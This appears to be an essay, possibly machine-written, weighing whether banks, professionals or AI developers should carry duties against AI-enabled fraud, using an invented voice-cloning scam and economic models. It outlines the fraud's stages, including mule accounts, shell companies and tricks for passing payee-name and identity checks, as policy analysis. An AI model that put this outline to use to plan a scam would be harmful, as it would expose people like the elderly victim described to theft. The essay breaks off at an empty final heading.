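# Regulating Banks and Professionals or AI Developers to Contain AI-Enabled Crime

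## How an AI-assisted fraud works and who could stop it

In AI-enabled fraud, artificial intelligence (AI) does part of the work, such as writing messages, cloning a voice or forging a document. Most of these frauds work like older scams. A criminal picks a victim, wins their trust, gets them to send money and moves the money out of reach. Payment firms gave a similar, though anecdotal, account to Open Banking (2026), the body behind Britain's standard for payments started from third-party apps. They said that fraud is becoming more sophisticated but not fundamentally different, and that its main driver is still social engineering, the manipulation of people rather than computers.

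A criminal needs other people's services at several points in a fraud, and a government that wants less of this crime can put duties on the suppliers. Gatekeepers are firms and professionals, such as banks, payment platforms, accountants, notaries and lawyers, who can refuse a service the criminal needs. AI developers are the companies that train AI models or offer access to them. Online platforms and phone companies could also be given duties, since most scams reach their victims through them. The choice among these groups depends partly on what each can see and when, as the following invented case illustrates.

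### One call, £20,000

Joan Petrie is 70 and has savings from the sale of a house. One afternoon her phone rings and she hears a voice that sounds like her son Mark's. The caller says he is at his solicitor's, his bank has blocked a transfer, and he will lose the flat he is buying unless £20,000 arrives by five o'clock. He reads out a sort code, an account number and a name. Joan pays from her banking app. Mark has been at work all afternoon and did not make the call.

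The criminals began some weeks earlier by choosing Joan. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, criminals who impersonate others often research their targets through social media, data breaches and earlier scams. AI makes this easier because a program can read thousands of profiles and pick out parents with savings. Joan's bank sees nothing yet, but the platform that hosts Mark's videos can spot and block an account that copies profiles in bulk. If the criminals sort the profiles with a commercial AI model, its developer can see and refuse the request, though the request may look like ordinary marketing work.

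Next the criminals need to clone the voice. Erukude, Marella and Veluru (2026) report in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* that a clone needs less than 30 seconds of audio, so one holiday video is enough. A company that sells voice cloning over the internet receives both the recording and the script, so it could ask for proof that the speaker consents, refuse a script that pleads for money, or close the account. These are AI developer safeguards, and how often they work has to be tested. But the criminals may instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Then no developer sees the recording or can refuse to clone the voice.

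The fraudster's call goes through a phone company, which sees the number, its history and the length of the call, but does not hear the conversation. The company can block a number or decline to carry calls that display a false one. It can also share information with banks. UK Finance describes a scheme called Scams Signal, in which mobile networks send signals to banks in real time.

AI makes the most difference to what Joan hears. A stranger posing as Mark would once have had to explain why he sounded different, but now the voice helps convince her that he is Mark. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) reports that older wire frauds usually took two to three days, while many frauds that use deepfakes (synthetic audio or video of real people) take under 90 minutes, and some impersonations of executives take 10 to 30 minutes. These times come from earlier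 surveys and mostly concern frauds on companies, so they are a rough guide to a call like Joan's. Only Joan and the criminals hear the call. If the criminals generate the speech live on a commercial service, its developer processes every sentence and could refuse to generate it. Otherwise only Joan can refuse, by hanging up and ringing Mark on the number she has for him.

Joan's bank is the sending firm, meaning the payment firm that serves the victim. It sees a sum far larger than her usual payments going to an account she has never paid, from her own phone and with her own passcode. AI has not changed this step. The payment passes any password check because Joan is making it herself. The bank can warn her, hold the payment, phone her or decline it. It also compares the name she typed with the name on the account, a check called Confirmation of Payee. The criminals expected this check, so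 they gave her the real name on the account and told her it was the solicitor's cashier. If Joan were in a branch, staff could also call the police under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, but she is paying from home. UK Finance counted 12,034 emergency calls under the scheme in 2025 and put the savings to customers at £58.8 million.

The £20,000 lands in a mule account, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. This one belongs to a student who lent it out for £300. Others are opened under fake identities. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection to banks, write in a foreword to UK Finance's report that criminals now use deepfakes when they open accounts and get past identity checks with "selfie injections". The student's bank, the receiving firm for Joan's payment, sees an account that normally holds a few hundred pounds take in £20,000 and send it on eleven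 minutes later. The bank can refuse to open an account, hold an incoming payment, or freeze any money that is left. UK Finance's intelligence unit counted 12,438 disrupted mules in 2025.

The money then goes from the student to a shell company, which has a registration and a bank account but no real business, as payment for a consultancy invoice. A company can explain large sums more easily than a student can. The criminals need a bank to hold the company's account and someone to register it, such as an accountant, a formation agent or, in some countries, a notary. They can use AI to forge the invoice, the contract and the director's proof of address. The bank and the professionals each see the client, or at least the client's documents, and can turn the client away. Many countries require them to carry out customer due diligence, which means checking who the client is, who owns the company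 and what the business is for. Erukude and colleagues list a similar real fraud from 2019, in which criminals cloned the voice of a German chief executive, got $243,000 out of a British energy subsidiary and moved the money to Mexico through a Hungarian shell account. For £20,000, criminals may not bother with a company, and then no accountant or notary has a chance to refuse them.

In the last step, in which AI plays little part, the criminals turn the balance into something they can keep, such as cash, a foreign deposit or cryptocurrency. A crypto exchange can see when a new customer converts the whole sum and tries to withdraw it immediately, and it can delay or refuse the withdrawal. Once the coins reach a wallet the criminals control, no firm can reverse the transfer.

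The companies best placed to notice the use of AI never see the payments. Companies that handle the money usually cannot tell whether the voice on the phone was real, but they may not need to know that to stop the payment.

### Authorised and unauthorised payments

Joan made the payment herself, which heavily affects who loses the £20,000. UK Finance divides all payment fraud into two types. In unauthorised fraud, someone else makes the payment without the account holder's permission, for instance with stolen card details. In authorised fraud, the criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. In Britain, Joan's kind of loss is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud because she pushes the money out of her account, whereas in a card payment the recipient pulls it.

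Suppose the criminals had instead used the same voice to get her to read out a one-time passcode that her bank had just texted her, and had then used it to make the £20,000 payment themselves. The payment would then be unauthorised, and her bank would normally refund her because she never gave the instruction to pay. UK Finance reports that criminals do trick card holders into revealing passcodes in this way, and that banks refund almost all card fraud cases.

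In the version where Joan pays, the bank followed her instructions, so she bears the loss unless a special rule or voluntary code shifts it. Since 7 October 2024, Britain's reimbursement requirement has made payment firms repay most victims of APP fraud. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), the rule caps each claim at £85,000, splits the repayment equally between the sending and receiving firms, and makes an exception for customers who took too little care. Joan would probably get her money back, with each bank paying about £10,000. The rule would not have covered her if the same voice had told her to pay a foreign account.

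### Three kinds of rule

People who argue about fraud often speak of making a firm "responsible", which can mean three different things.

A government can order a firm to take specific precautions and punish it for not taking them, whether or not anybody loses money. Confirmation of Payee and customer due diligence both work this way, as would a law that made voice-cloning companies check their users' identities. The firm knows exactly what it must do, but it has no further duty once it has done it, so a bank that ran the name check on Joan's payment has complied even though the money is gone.

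A government can instead make the firm bear the loss, as the reimbursement requirement does. A change in the rules on who bears a fraud loss is called a liability shift. It lets the firm choose its own precautions and gives it a reason to look for better ones. Economists would place the liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply. This approach works only if someone can connect the loss to the firm, which is easy with Joan's bank because it has a record of the payment, but hard with a company whose software may or may not have produced the voice.

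Or the firm may only have to report. A gatekeeper that suspects criminal money must send the authorities a suspicious activity report. The report may come after the money has moved, so it helps the next victim more than Joan. Investigators can use these reports to connect the student's bank with the shell company's accountant, even though neither knows about the other.

One firm can carry all three duties at once, and British banks do.

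### What fraud costs, and how much of it involves AI

UK Finance recorded £1.28 billion of payment fraud in 2025 across 4.06 million cases, 3.8 million of them unauthorised. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports UK Finance's latest figures, which cover the first half of 2026.

| UK payment fraud | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All losses | £1,279.8m | £659.5m |
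| Unauthorised | £703.4m | £343.5m |
| APP fraud | £576.4m | £316m |
| APP losses returned to victims | £354.3m (61%) | £205.7m (65%) |

Losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose by 19% in 2025 and were 22% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while losses to unauthorised fraud fell slightly in both periods. However, UK Finance counts a case when the payment firm closes it, and victims of investment scams can take years to realise they were defrauded, so part of the rise comes from fraud committed in earlier years.

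Joan's case is useful for tracing the steps of a fraud, but it doesn't represent where most of the money is lost. Victims lost £221.5 million to investment scams in 2025, more than to any other type. They lost £92.4 million to scams in which the criminal poses as the police, a bank or another organisation, and losses in both categories included in that total were the lowest on record. Losses to scams that impersonate a relative are smaller still, at least at one large bank. Santander (2026) reported that its customers lost £160,000 to "Hi Dad" scams in the first half of 2026, out of about £36 million lost to all APP scams.

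None of these British figures separates out fraud that involved AI. UK Finance breaks down APP fraud by scam type, payment type, payment channel and place of origin. The consumer group Which? (2026) linked the sharp rise in APP fraud to AI-driven scams, which may be right, but the data can neither confirm nor refute it. Frontier Economics, which the UK payments regulator hired to evaluate the reimbursement requirement, thought that AI would probably have increased fraud without the rule but could not quantify by how much.

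The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives official US figures, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It records losses of $20.9 billion in 2025. The FBI marked 22,364 of about a million complaints as "AI related", with losses of $893 million, or roughly 4% of the total. About $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, and just over $5 million came from "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice may plead for help as Mark's did.

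The 4% could be too high or too low. A complaint counts as AI related if it mentions AI at all, so one about a fake "AI trading" scheme would qualify even if the scammers never used an AI model. But the FBI compares the $632 million with $8.6 billion of investment losses overall and concludes that many victims do not realise AI may have played a part. Joan, for example, would know that the caller was not Mark, but not whether the voice was software or a good mimic.

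beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate that tries to account for unreported crimes. It puts total losses at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have scaled up the official figures. If so, its AI figure has the same weaknesses as the FBI's.

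Better records could show that criminals used AI in a fraud, but not whether the fraud would have failed without it. Joan, for example, might have believed a text message. Going by victims' descriptions, AI was involved in a few per cent of reported American losses. The share in which criminals used it may be much higher, and the share it caused is unknown.

### Three answers

One answer is to put the duty to stop fraud on gatekeepers, the firms that handle the payments and paperwork. Criminals have to get paid whatever tools they use, and these firms already know their customers and have legal duties towards them.

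Another option is to regulate AI developers. The argument is that AI lets a small group run thousands of convincing scams at once, so a developer that refuses to serve that group stops all of them before they reach a victim.

The remaining option is to divide the duty to stop the fraud, or the loss from it, among the firms along its route, chiefly banks, online platforms and phone companies. UK Finance is pressing for a version of this and has an interest in it, because its members now pay. Business Quarter reports that, by UK Finance's count, 58% of APP cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms and 16% over telecoms networks, with each accounting for a third of the losses.

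Supporters of the three part company on a handful of questions:

- Who can recognise a fraud early enough to refuse, and with how many mistakes? Joan's bank had a few seconds and an unusual payment to go on. A voice-cloning company might have had weeks, but only a short recording and a script.
- Where do the criminals go next? Displacement, the movement of crime to a method, channel or victim that a new rule does not cover, could take them to open-weight models, to a laxer bank or to a foreign account.
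- What do honest people pay? A bank that holds every large payment to a new account will hold many real house deposits, and a developer that refuses anything resembling a plea for money will refuse novelists and fraud trainers.
- Does anyone have to prove that AI was used? A rule on payments can ignore the matter. A rule that charges AI developers for losses cannot, and it also has to identify whose model it was.
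- Can the firm that pays do anything about the fraud? If it cannot, the rule compensates the victim and leaves the crime where it was.

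## The case for putting the duty on banks and professionals

The argument for regulating gatekeepers long predates today's AI. In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should punish people who were not the main perpetrators or beneficiaries of a wrong but might have prevented it, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He used the term "gatekeeper liability" for penalties on private parties who can disrupt a wrong by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Such penalties usually supplement the pursuit of the criminals themselves.

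### Kraakman's four conditions

A bank that carries a fraudster's payment is usually innocent of the fraud, so Kraakman wanted good reasons before the law required it to help prevent fraud. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes his four conditions for imposing that duty.

The wrongdoing must be serious, and the penalties a state can realistically impose must fail to deter it. In *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior*, Huang (2023) explains that a rational criminal weighs the gain from a crime against the punishment and the chance of getting caught. Heavy fines do not deter people who cannot pay them, and prison is expensive, so the state has to catch more criminals, which is also expensive. Joan's callers are hard to deter because they may live abroad and call from a false number. This condition concerns the crime, so it holds whether the duty falls on her bank or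 on a notary who certified the shell company's founding documents.

Another of Kraakman's conditions is that gatekeepers do not have enough reason of their own to stop the crime. Without a special rule, Joan's bank risks only losing her as a customer when she sends £20,000 to a criminal. The student's bank has even less reason to act, because Joan is not its customer. Some gatekeepers, such as Huang's example of auditors, do have a commercial reason to be strict. If an auditor misses a fraud, investors may distrust its other clients, and companies then avoid hiring it. A notary has little such reason, because Joan will never hear the notary's name and a client who wants a shell company prefers a notary who asks few questions.

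Reliability is the condition that most clearly separates banks from notaries. A gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the wrong whatever the criminals want and wherever else they could go. Joan chose her bank years ago, and her savings cannot leave without passing through it. The criminals chose the student's bank themselves, and could have tried another if it had refused the account. A notary is even easier to replace. Van Loo (2020) points out in *The New Gatekeepers* that the client of a traditional gatekeeper such as an auditor can respond to a refusal by taking its business elsewhere, which weakens the gatekeeper's independence. A duty on every bank or notary in a country removes most of these alternatives at home, but criminals could still use foreign accounts and companies.

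Lastly, legal rules must be able to make gatekeepers detect wrongdoing at reasonable cost. Banks already run every payment through a computer, so adding another check costs little. A notary has to read documents and question a client, which takes professional time for every company. In Huang's analysis, a gatekeeper whose duty is to refuse wrongdoers makes less effort when the police catch fewer of them, because its own failures are then rarely discovered. A reimbursement rule avoids this problem for banks, since Joan will report her own loss. The notary's mistake is discovered only if an investigator traces the money to the shell company, so a government that wants careful notaries has to prescribe checks and inspect files.

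Kraakman distinguished three kinds of gatekeeper. Whistleblowers tell the authorities, bouncers turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones watch and influence a client over a long relationship. A bank is mostly a bouncer, but it acts as a whistleblower when it files a suspicious activity report. Zittrain explains that lawyers and accountants can be chaperones because they come to know a client's business and their job is to know the rules that bind it. An accountant who kept the shell company's books for a year would notice that it claimed to be a consultancy but had no consultants. A notary who meets the company's director once, for half an hour, acts as a bouncer and has less information than the bank.

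Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent third parties. Huang adds that when one bank tightens its checks, it may push criminals towards its competitors. The competitors then tighten theirs, and all of them end up spending more than is useful to society. Some customers also lose out. Huang cites banks that left Caribbean countries rather than carry the risk of serving them, and people with risky profiles who struggle to get an account.

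Under Kraakman's conditions, the case for the duty is strong for the sending bank, weaker for the receiving bank, and weakest for a professional whom criminals can replace.

### The cheapest party to stop it

Economists reach a similar conclusion more directly, from the principle that a loss should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it for the least money. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the principle famous in a 1970 book on accident law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Joan's bank could prevent a fraud like hers by spending £50, and the voice-cloning company by spending £400. If the law makes the bank bear the £20,000 loss, the bank will spend the £50. If the law makes the cloning company bear it, the same result costs society £400, unless the company can find the right bank and pay it to prevent the fraud, which strangers rarely arrange. This reasoning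 applies even if nobody is to blame.

Creti and Verdier (2011), in *Fraud, Investments and Liability Regimes in Payment Platforms*, worked out what a liability rule does to spending on prevention. They modelled unauthorised card fraud. A payment platform, such as a card network, decides what share of each fraud loss the shops must bear, and each shop then decides how much to spend on detecting fraud. Call the shop's share *s*, the chance that a payment is fraudulent *x*, and the loss from an undetected fraud *L*. Spending an amount *e* raises the chance *q* of catching the fraud and has a cost *C*. When consumers bear none of the loss, the shop spends up to the point where

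*s · x · L · q′(e) = C′(e)*

The left side is what the shop saves by spending slightly more, and the right side is what the extra spending costs. A shop that bears a larger share of the loss saves more from each fraud it catches, so it spends more.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that fraud costs 50p per payment on average if nobody acts, and that catching a fraction *q* of it costs *q*²/2 pounds per payment. A shop that bears none of the loss catches nothing. A shop that bears half catches 25% of the fraud, and the remaining fraud plus the cost of prevention comes to about 41p per payment. A shop that bears all of it catches 50%, and the total falls to 37.5p. In this simple case, the party doing the detecting spends the amount that minimises the total only if it bears the full loss. By the same reasoning, Britain's equal split of losses between sending and receiving firms may give each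 of them half the incentive it would have if it bore the full loss, a drawback worth accepting if both need to act.

Creti and Verdier found that as shops bear more of the fraud losses, fewer of them accept the card. A bank facing the same incentive might close risky accounts or refuse payments that it would once have carried. They also found that a platform that invests in fraud prevention may shift more of the losses to shops than is best for society, because this lets it capture some of the shops' gains. That is a reason for a government, rather than the payment industry, to write the rule.

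Creti and Verdier also cite an older result that if one side bears the whole loss from an accident, the other has no financial reason to be careful. This is the argument for Britain's exception for careless customers.

The model doesn't establish whether liability reduces fraud. The number of attempted frauds is fixed in the model, so criminals never move to another target, and the prediction that liability raises spending depends on shops being risk-neutral. Testing the model requires data on real losses under different rules, and a comparison of fraud categories by Tyler Moore, who studies the economics of security, is useful for this.

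### Why a model cannot recognise a scam

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument specific to AI in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The message may say only that a project is due today and the details are attached. The harm is in the attachment, which the AI model never receives. An honest manager might send the same words, so a model could avoid ever writing a phishing email only by refusing to write emails.

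They conclude that defences belong mainly where criminals use the output. They expect that a developer relying on its model's refusals will help criminals who phrase a request innocently and turn away honest users. For phishing, they prefer email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They do want models to refuse to produce material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children.

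A model might judge requests better if it knew more about its user, but in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would require giving it wide access to personal information, which creates new security risks. They also describe an attack made of separate steps: reading social media profiles, choosing targets, writing messages and using the stolen passwords. Each step looks harmless, and only the attacker's own program connects them. This second argument is weaker when a criminal hands the whole job to a single AI agent that a developer hosts, because the developer then has a record of every step.

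Narayanan and Kapoor still hold developers partly responsible. They think reviewing an account's past requests is much easier than judging each one as it arrives, because a reviewer may have hundreds of requests to examine and sometimes the finished attack. Citing the least-cost avoider principle, they would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. They also concede that defences outside the model place a heavy burden on everyone else and that developers ought morally to bear some of it, though they see no legal tool for making them do so.

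A duty on banks extends their argument, since the defences they name are mostly filters and secure software. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, agrees that policy has to focus on the effects of misuse, partly because skilled criminals can run open models with no restrictions. For fraud with cloned voices, however, Rescorla recommends better ways to verify who is calling. The argument can be extended to banks because a payment is also a use of the output. Joan's bank can see £20,000 leaving for an account she has never paid, so it does not have to judge whether "I need £20,000 by five o'clock" is a line from a novel.

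### When restricting the AI is worth it

Comparing the two kinds of duty requires weighing the harm prevented against the honest use lost. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) offers a way to do this, based on a "Misuse Chain". A criminal first needs certain capabilities, some from AI and some not, then carries out the misuse, which causes harm, and afterwards society responds. A government can restrict the capabilities, limit the harm or act after it, for example by punishing the criminal.

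Gatekeepers can act at more than one point in this chain. Holding Joan's payment would limit the harm. Refusing to open the student's account or set up the shell company would deny the criminals a capability that has nothing to do with AI. Anderljung and Hazell make the same point about chemical weapons, where governments control the ingredients more than the knowledge of what is toxic.

Nearly every measure against misuse also gets in the way of honest use, and they call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They estimate it by multiplying four ratios:

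- the number of misuses to the number of honest uses;
- the harm of an average misuse to the value of an average honest use;
- the share of misuses that the measure catches to the share of honest uses it catches by mistake;
- the measure's effect on a misuse it catches to its effect on an honest use it catches.

"Protecting Society from AI Misuse" argues that restrictions on AI capabilities are most likely to be justified when measures at other stages do not work well enough, the harm is large, and the restriction would barely affect legitimate use. An AI that designs new toxins meets all three conditions, partly because it is hard to defend a population against a chemical weapon.

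They are more ambivalent about spear phishing, in which the criminal tailors the message to one victim. A developer cannot easily tell such a message from marketing, and a determined criminal could retrain a model to write it anyway. They still favour requiring developers to offer advanced models only through services they control, log suspicious requests and investigate users who keep making them. But they suggest that the most effective measures may be those that limit the harm, such as software that flags suspicious messages, because these work without establishing whether AI wrote the message.

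*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to expect the case for regulating developers rather than banks and professionals to weaken further over time, which is that training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. It cites an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and a company that offered the same performance two years later for a tenth of the price. As more people can build a capable model, governments have to supervise more developers, including smaller ones. Some will release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from models whose files they have.

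Bernardi and colleagues therefore urge governments to prepare society for AI that criminals already have. They sort measures into those that make the harmful use harder, those that stop it from succeeding, and those that reduce the damage once it has succeeded. Against spear phishing, a company could keep staff contact details private, train staff and warn them of suspect emails, and plant false documents among the real ones so that stolen files are less useful. In Joan's case, the equivalents would be making mule accounts hard to obtain, holding her payment, and repaying her afterwards. They present such measures as a complement to controls on AI, so their paper supports stronger duties on gatekeepers but not leaving developers alone.

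### A worked example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 scams would each cost the victim £2,000. A bank handles the 1,000 payments among a million honest ones, and an AI developer handles the 1,000 requests for scam scripts among a million honest requests. The bank stops 60% of the scams and wrongly stops 1% of honest payments, each at a cost of £10 in staff time and delay. The developer can choose between two methods. Filtering each request also stops 60% of the scams, but it wrongly refuses 10% of honest requests, at £2 each, because scam scripts look so much like honest ones. Reviewing whole accounts stops only 30% of the scams but makes a mistake on just 0.1% of honest requests, at £30 each because the user temporarily loses the account.

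| Screen | Scams stopped | Honest uses stopped | Cost of those mistakes | Cost per scam stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 600 | 10,000 | £100,000 | £167 |
| Developer, each request | 600 | 100,000 | £200,000 | £333 |
| Developer, whole accounts | 300 | 1,000 | £30,000 | £100 |

Every screen is worth having because each prevents a £2,000 loss for far less than that. But even the bank stops about 17 honest payments for every scam. The bank's screen is cheaper than the developer's filter because it makes a tenth as many mistakes. The account review is cheaper than either but misses 700 of the scams. Given these numbers, a government would want the developer to review accounts and the bank to catch the scams that get through.

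The cost of stopping a scam depends on how rare scams are among the cases checked. The bank knows the size of each payment and whether the customer has paid that account before. If it checks only large payments to new accounts, and these include 900 of the scams and 50,000 honest payments, the same screen stops 540 scams and 500 honest payments, at about £9 per scam. The developer of a general-purpose model may have to find the same 1,000 requests among 100 million honest ones. Its account review then makes 100,000 mistakes, and each scam stopped costs £10,000, five times what the victim would have lost. A company that sells only voice cloning has a better chance, because it can concentrate on customers who cannot show that the speaker agreed.

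The figures also assume that criminals who are stopped do not try again. If half the criminals the developer turns away switch to an open-weight model, the account review in the table costs £200 per scam stopped and loses its advantage. The bank's cost rises in the same way if criminals find another victim after a payment is blocked.

### The objection that banks act too late

Critics of this approach object that a gatekeeper steps in only at the last moment. By the time Joan opens her banking app, the criminals have frightened her, given her a deadline and prepared her for the bank's checks. The bank has seconds to decide, and if it wrongly approves the payment, the money is gone. It also has to stop each fraud separately, while the criminals can use AI to start thousands more. Jagtiani and colleagues reported that many deepfake frauds now take minutes rather than days, which strengthens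 the objection.

Anderljung and Hazell reply that those who intervene later are less likely to harm honest users, because they know more, including what the criminal produced with the AI and what he did with it. They consider restrictions on capabilities blunt because such restrictions apply so long before the harm. Societies already deal with deliberate harm mostly by punishing crimes rather than trying to pre-empt them.

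The other answer is that gatekeepers can also act early. The criminals needed the student's account before they rang Joan, and may have needed the shell company weeks earlier. They could have hired a good mimic instead of using AI, but they would still have needed somewhere to send the money. Zittrain's history gives a parallel. When file-sharing networks stopped relying on central services that the law could shut down, he expected copyright owners to turn to the software's developers, whom he thought a less palatable target. Fraudsters still depend on companies that can refuse them, so a government has less need to put the duty on AI developers.

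This answers the objection for fraud better than for other crimes. Someone who uses AI to make fake sexual images of a classmate may never need a bank, and the harm is done when the images spread. With a new toxin, the useful gatekeeper is the laboratory or chemical supplier that fills the order. Even in fraud, the reply depends on the bank being able to act on what it learns. A customer coached to say she is buying a flat may get her payment approved even when staff suspect fraud.

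### Claims that need evidence

The argument depends on several empirical claims, including that making banks pay reduces fraud rather than only moving the loss from victims to banks or the crime elsewhere. Recent British figures count against this claim but do not refute it. Losses to APP fraud kept rising in the first half of 2026, with the reimbursement requirement in force throughout, but some of those cases were old, and losses might have risen faster without the rule. Still, supporters need better evidence than a model of card payments.

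Real error rates could also reverse the ranking in the worked example. If banks wrongly stop one payment in ten, or if tests show that developers' safeguards can pick out scammers with few mistakes, the developer may be the least-cost avoider.

For notaries, accountants and lawyers, the most doubtful claim is that refusing a client prevents crime, since the client can easily try another office. If refusals do prevent crime, decades of anti-money-laundering duties should have had some visible effect on the amount of crime.

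Narayanan and Kapoor show why a model may lack the context to recognise a criminal, but gatekeepers can be fooled too, including by criminals using AI. A forged passport or deepfaked selfie can deceive a notary, or a bank opening an account. It does much less to hide a £20,000 payment to a stranger, so AI may widen the difference in reliability between gatekeepers who check documents and those who monitor payments.

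## The case for putting the duty on AI developers

Joan's bank could have stopped one payment. The company that sold the criminals their voice-cloning service could have closed their account a week earlier, which would have stopped Joan's call and every other call they planned to make with it. People who want to put duties on AI developers start from this difference. They add that developers earn money from these tools and currently pay for almost none of the fraud.

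### One change reaches every user

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes regulating the companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models that other firms adapt, as a sensible starting point. These companies are few, generally well resourced, and able to take effective measures. A developer can change a model it hosts for every user at once, whereas a government that wants notaries to ask better questions has to train and inspect them all over the country.

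Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, made a similar point in a June 2024 speech, *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*. He argued that outcomes improve when the people who answer for them are those most able to affect them. His example was Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after booking. A Canadian tribunal ruled against the airline, although the company that ran the underlying language model was far better able to fix the fault.

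The value of a ban depends on how long it stops criminals from operating. A hypothetical gang that makes 1,000 scam calls a week and gets £2,000 from one call in a hundred steals £20,000 a week. If the gang needs a week to get around a ban, the ban saves victims £20,000. If the gang works a 40-hour week and can open a new account within an hour, the ban saves £500. Developers therefore have to make it hard for banned customers to come back.

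Developers also see requests that nobody else sees. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a model cannot tell a scam message from an honest one, but that objection is strongest for a single request. A novelist might want one script in which a son begs for money. A customer who uploads the voices of forty strangers and has each ask a parent for money before five o'clock is probably running a scam. Joan's bank would miss this pattern because it never sees the scripts aimed at the other thirty-nine parents.

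Without a rule, the developer has little reason to look for criminal use. Banning the gang loses it a subscription and takes staff time, and if it does nothing, Joan cannot complain because she does not know whose software she heard. Kraakman's condition that gatekeepers lack a sufficient reason of their own to act therefore seems to hold even more clearly for developers than for banks. AI developers do not have to contribute to the refunds that victims of APP fraud in Britain receive. Coyle's *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* describes the same imbalance for AI assistants that shop for customers. Customers and payment firms bear the losses, while developers are often not subject to strict liability, which makes a producer pay for damage from a defective product even if it took care.

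A duty on developers can also reach crimes that involve no payment. An image company that checks for consent before altering a photograph of a real person guards against both fraud and fake sexual images for the cost of one precaution.

Kraakman's reliability condition is harder for developers to meet. Williams and colleagues describe a large and growing number of downstream developers, from individuals to big corporations, who modify models that others built. Some weaken a model's safety features, on purpose or by accident, which can make rules on the original developer ineffective. Williams and colleagues expect that governments will have to require original developers to guard against such changes, and may also need to regulate some downstream developers. A company can refuse to let customers retrain a model it hosts, but it cannot take back model files it has published, so for open-weight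 models the duty has to apply before release. The argument that developers are few therefore suits the largest models better than voice cloning, which a small firm can offer by adapting someone else's model.

### Hsu's proposal to split refunds three ways

In an April 2024 speech, *Elevating Fairness, 2024*, Hsu proposed that the United States debate Britain's equal split of APP refunds between the two banks. Where AI played a role in the fraud, the two banks and the AI platform could each bear a third. Hsu called this "a good starting point for consideration". It would protect customers and give strong incentives to the firms best placed to develop defences. Under such a rule, each of Joan's two banks would pay about £6,667 instead of £10,000, and the AI platform would pay the rest.

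Adding a third payer gives another firm a reason to look for fraud, but it weakens the two banks' incentive to do so. The card-payment example from the previous section can show how the two effects balance. Its costs of fraud and detection stay the same, and we assume that the firms' checks work independently and that each firm chooses its spending based on what the others do.

| Who bears the loss | Each bank catches | Developer catches | Caught in all | Fraud plus prevention, per payment |
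|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two banks, half each | 20% | – | 36% | 36.0p |
| Banks and developer, a third each; developer as good as a bank | 13% | 13% | 33% | 35.7p |
| The same; developer detects fraud at half a bank's cost | 11% | 26% | 42% | 32.1p |
| The same; developer can detect nothing | 14% | 0% | 27% | 38.8p |

With these numbers, Hsu's split is worth having if developers can detect fraud more cheaply than banks can. If developers are only as good at it as banks, the split makes almost no difference, and if they cannot detect fraud at all, more of it gets through.

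Joan's callers might have used one company's model to sort profiles, another's to write the script and a third's to clone the voice. Hsu did not explain in the speech which of these would count as the AI platform, or address the case where the criminals used an open-weight model and there is no platform to charge.

In the June speech, Hsu gave a partial answer. Cloud computing companies and their customers already divide security tasks depending on the service the customer buys, and Hsu thought the AI industry could do the same for the infrastructure, the model and the application. A consortium of over 280 organisations attached to the US AI Safety Institute could work out the details. Hsu doubted that contracts and lawsuits alone would enforce this division, and listed as alternatives a self-regulatory body like the one that polices American stockbrokers, the membership rules of payment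 networks, and split refunds on the British model. The OCC supervises banks, so it could not have imposed the division on AI companies by itself.

### A liability regime for deepfake software

In *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, Alison Lui of Liverpool John Moores University and Andrea Miglionico of the University of Reading argue that consumer protection law does not explicitly target the companies that make deepfake software or the social media platforms that carry the deepfakes. They propose dividing liability among a deepfake's creators, the software developers and the platforms, in proportion to what each contributed. They accept that the creators are often anonymous, so in practice the companies would pay.

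Under Lui and Miglionico's proposal, developers would need a licence before releasing their software and would be liable for negligence if they failed to run adequate risk management and verification to prevent misuse such as scams. Lui and Miglionico concede that deepfake software has beneficial uses, that these measures may not catch malicious users in time, and that a badly judged division of responsibility could place disproportionate costs on AI companies. They suggest that regulators could license face-swapping software, which both advertisers and investment fraudsters use, by requiring safeguards that detect the purpose of the synthetic media. This faces the difficulty Narayanan and Kapoor raise, because purpose is what the software is least able to detect.

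### What a duty could require, and what would breach it

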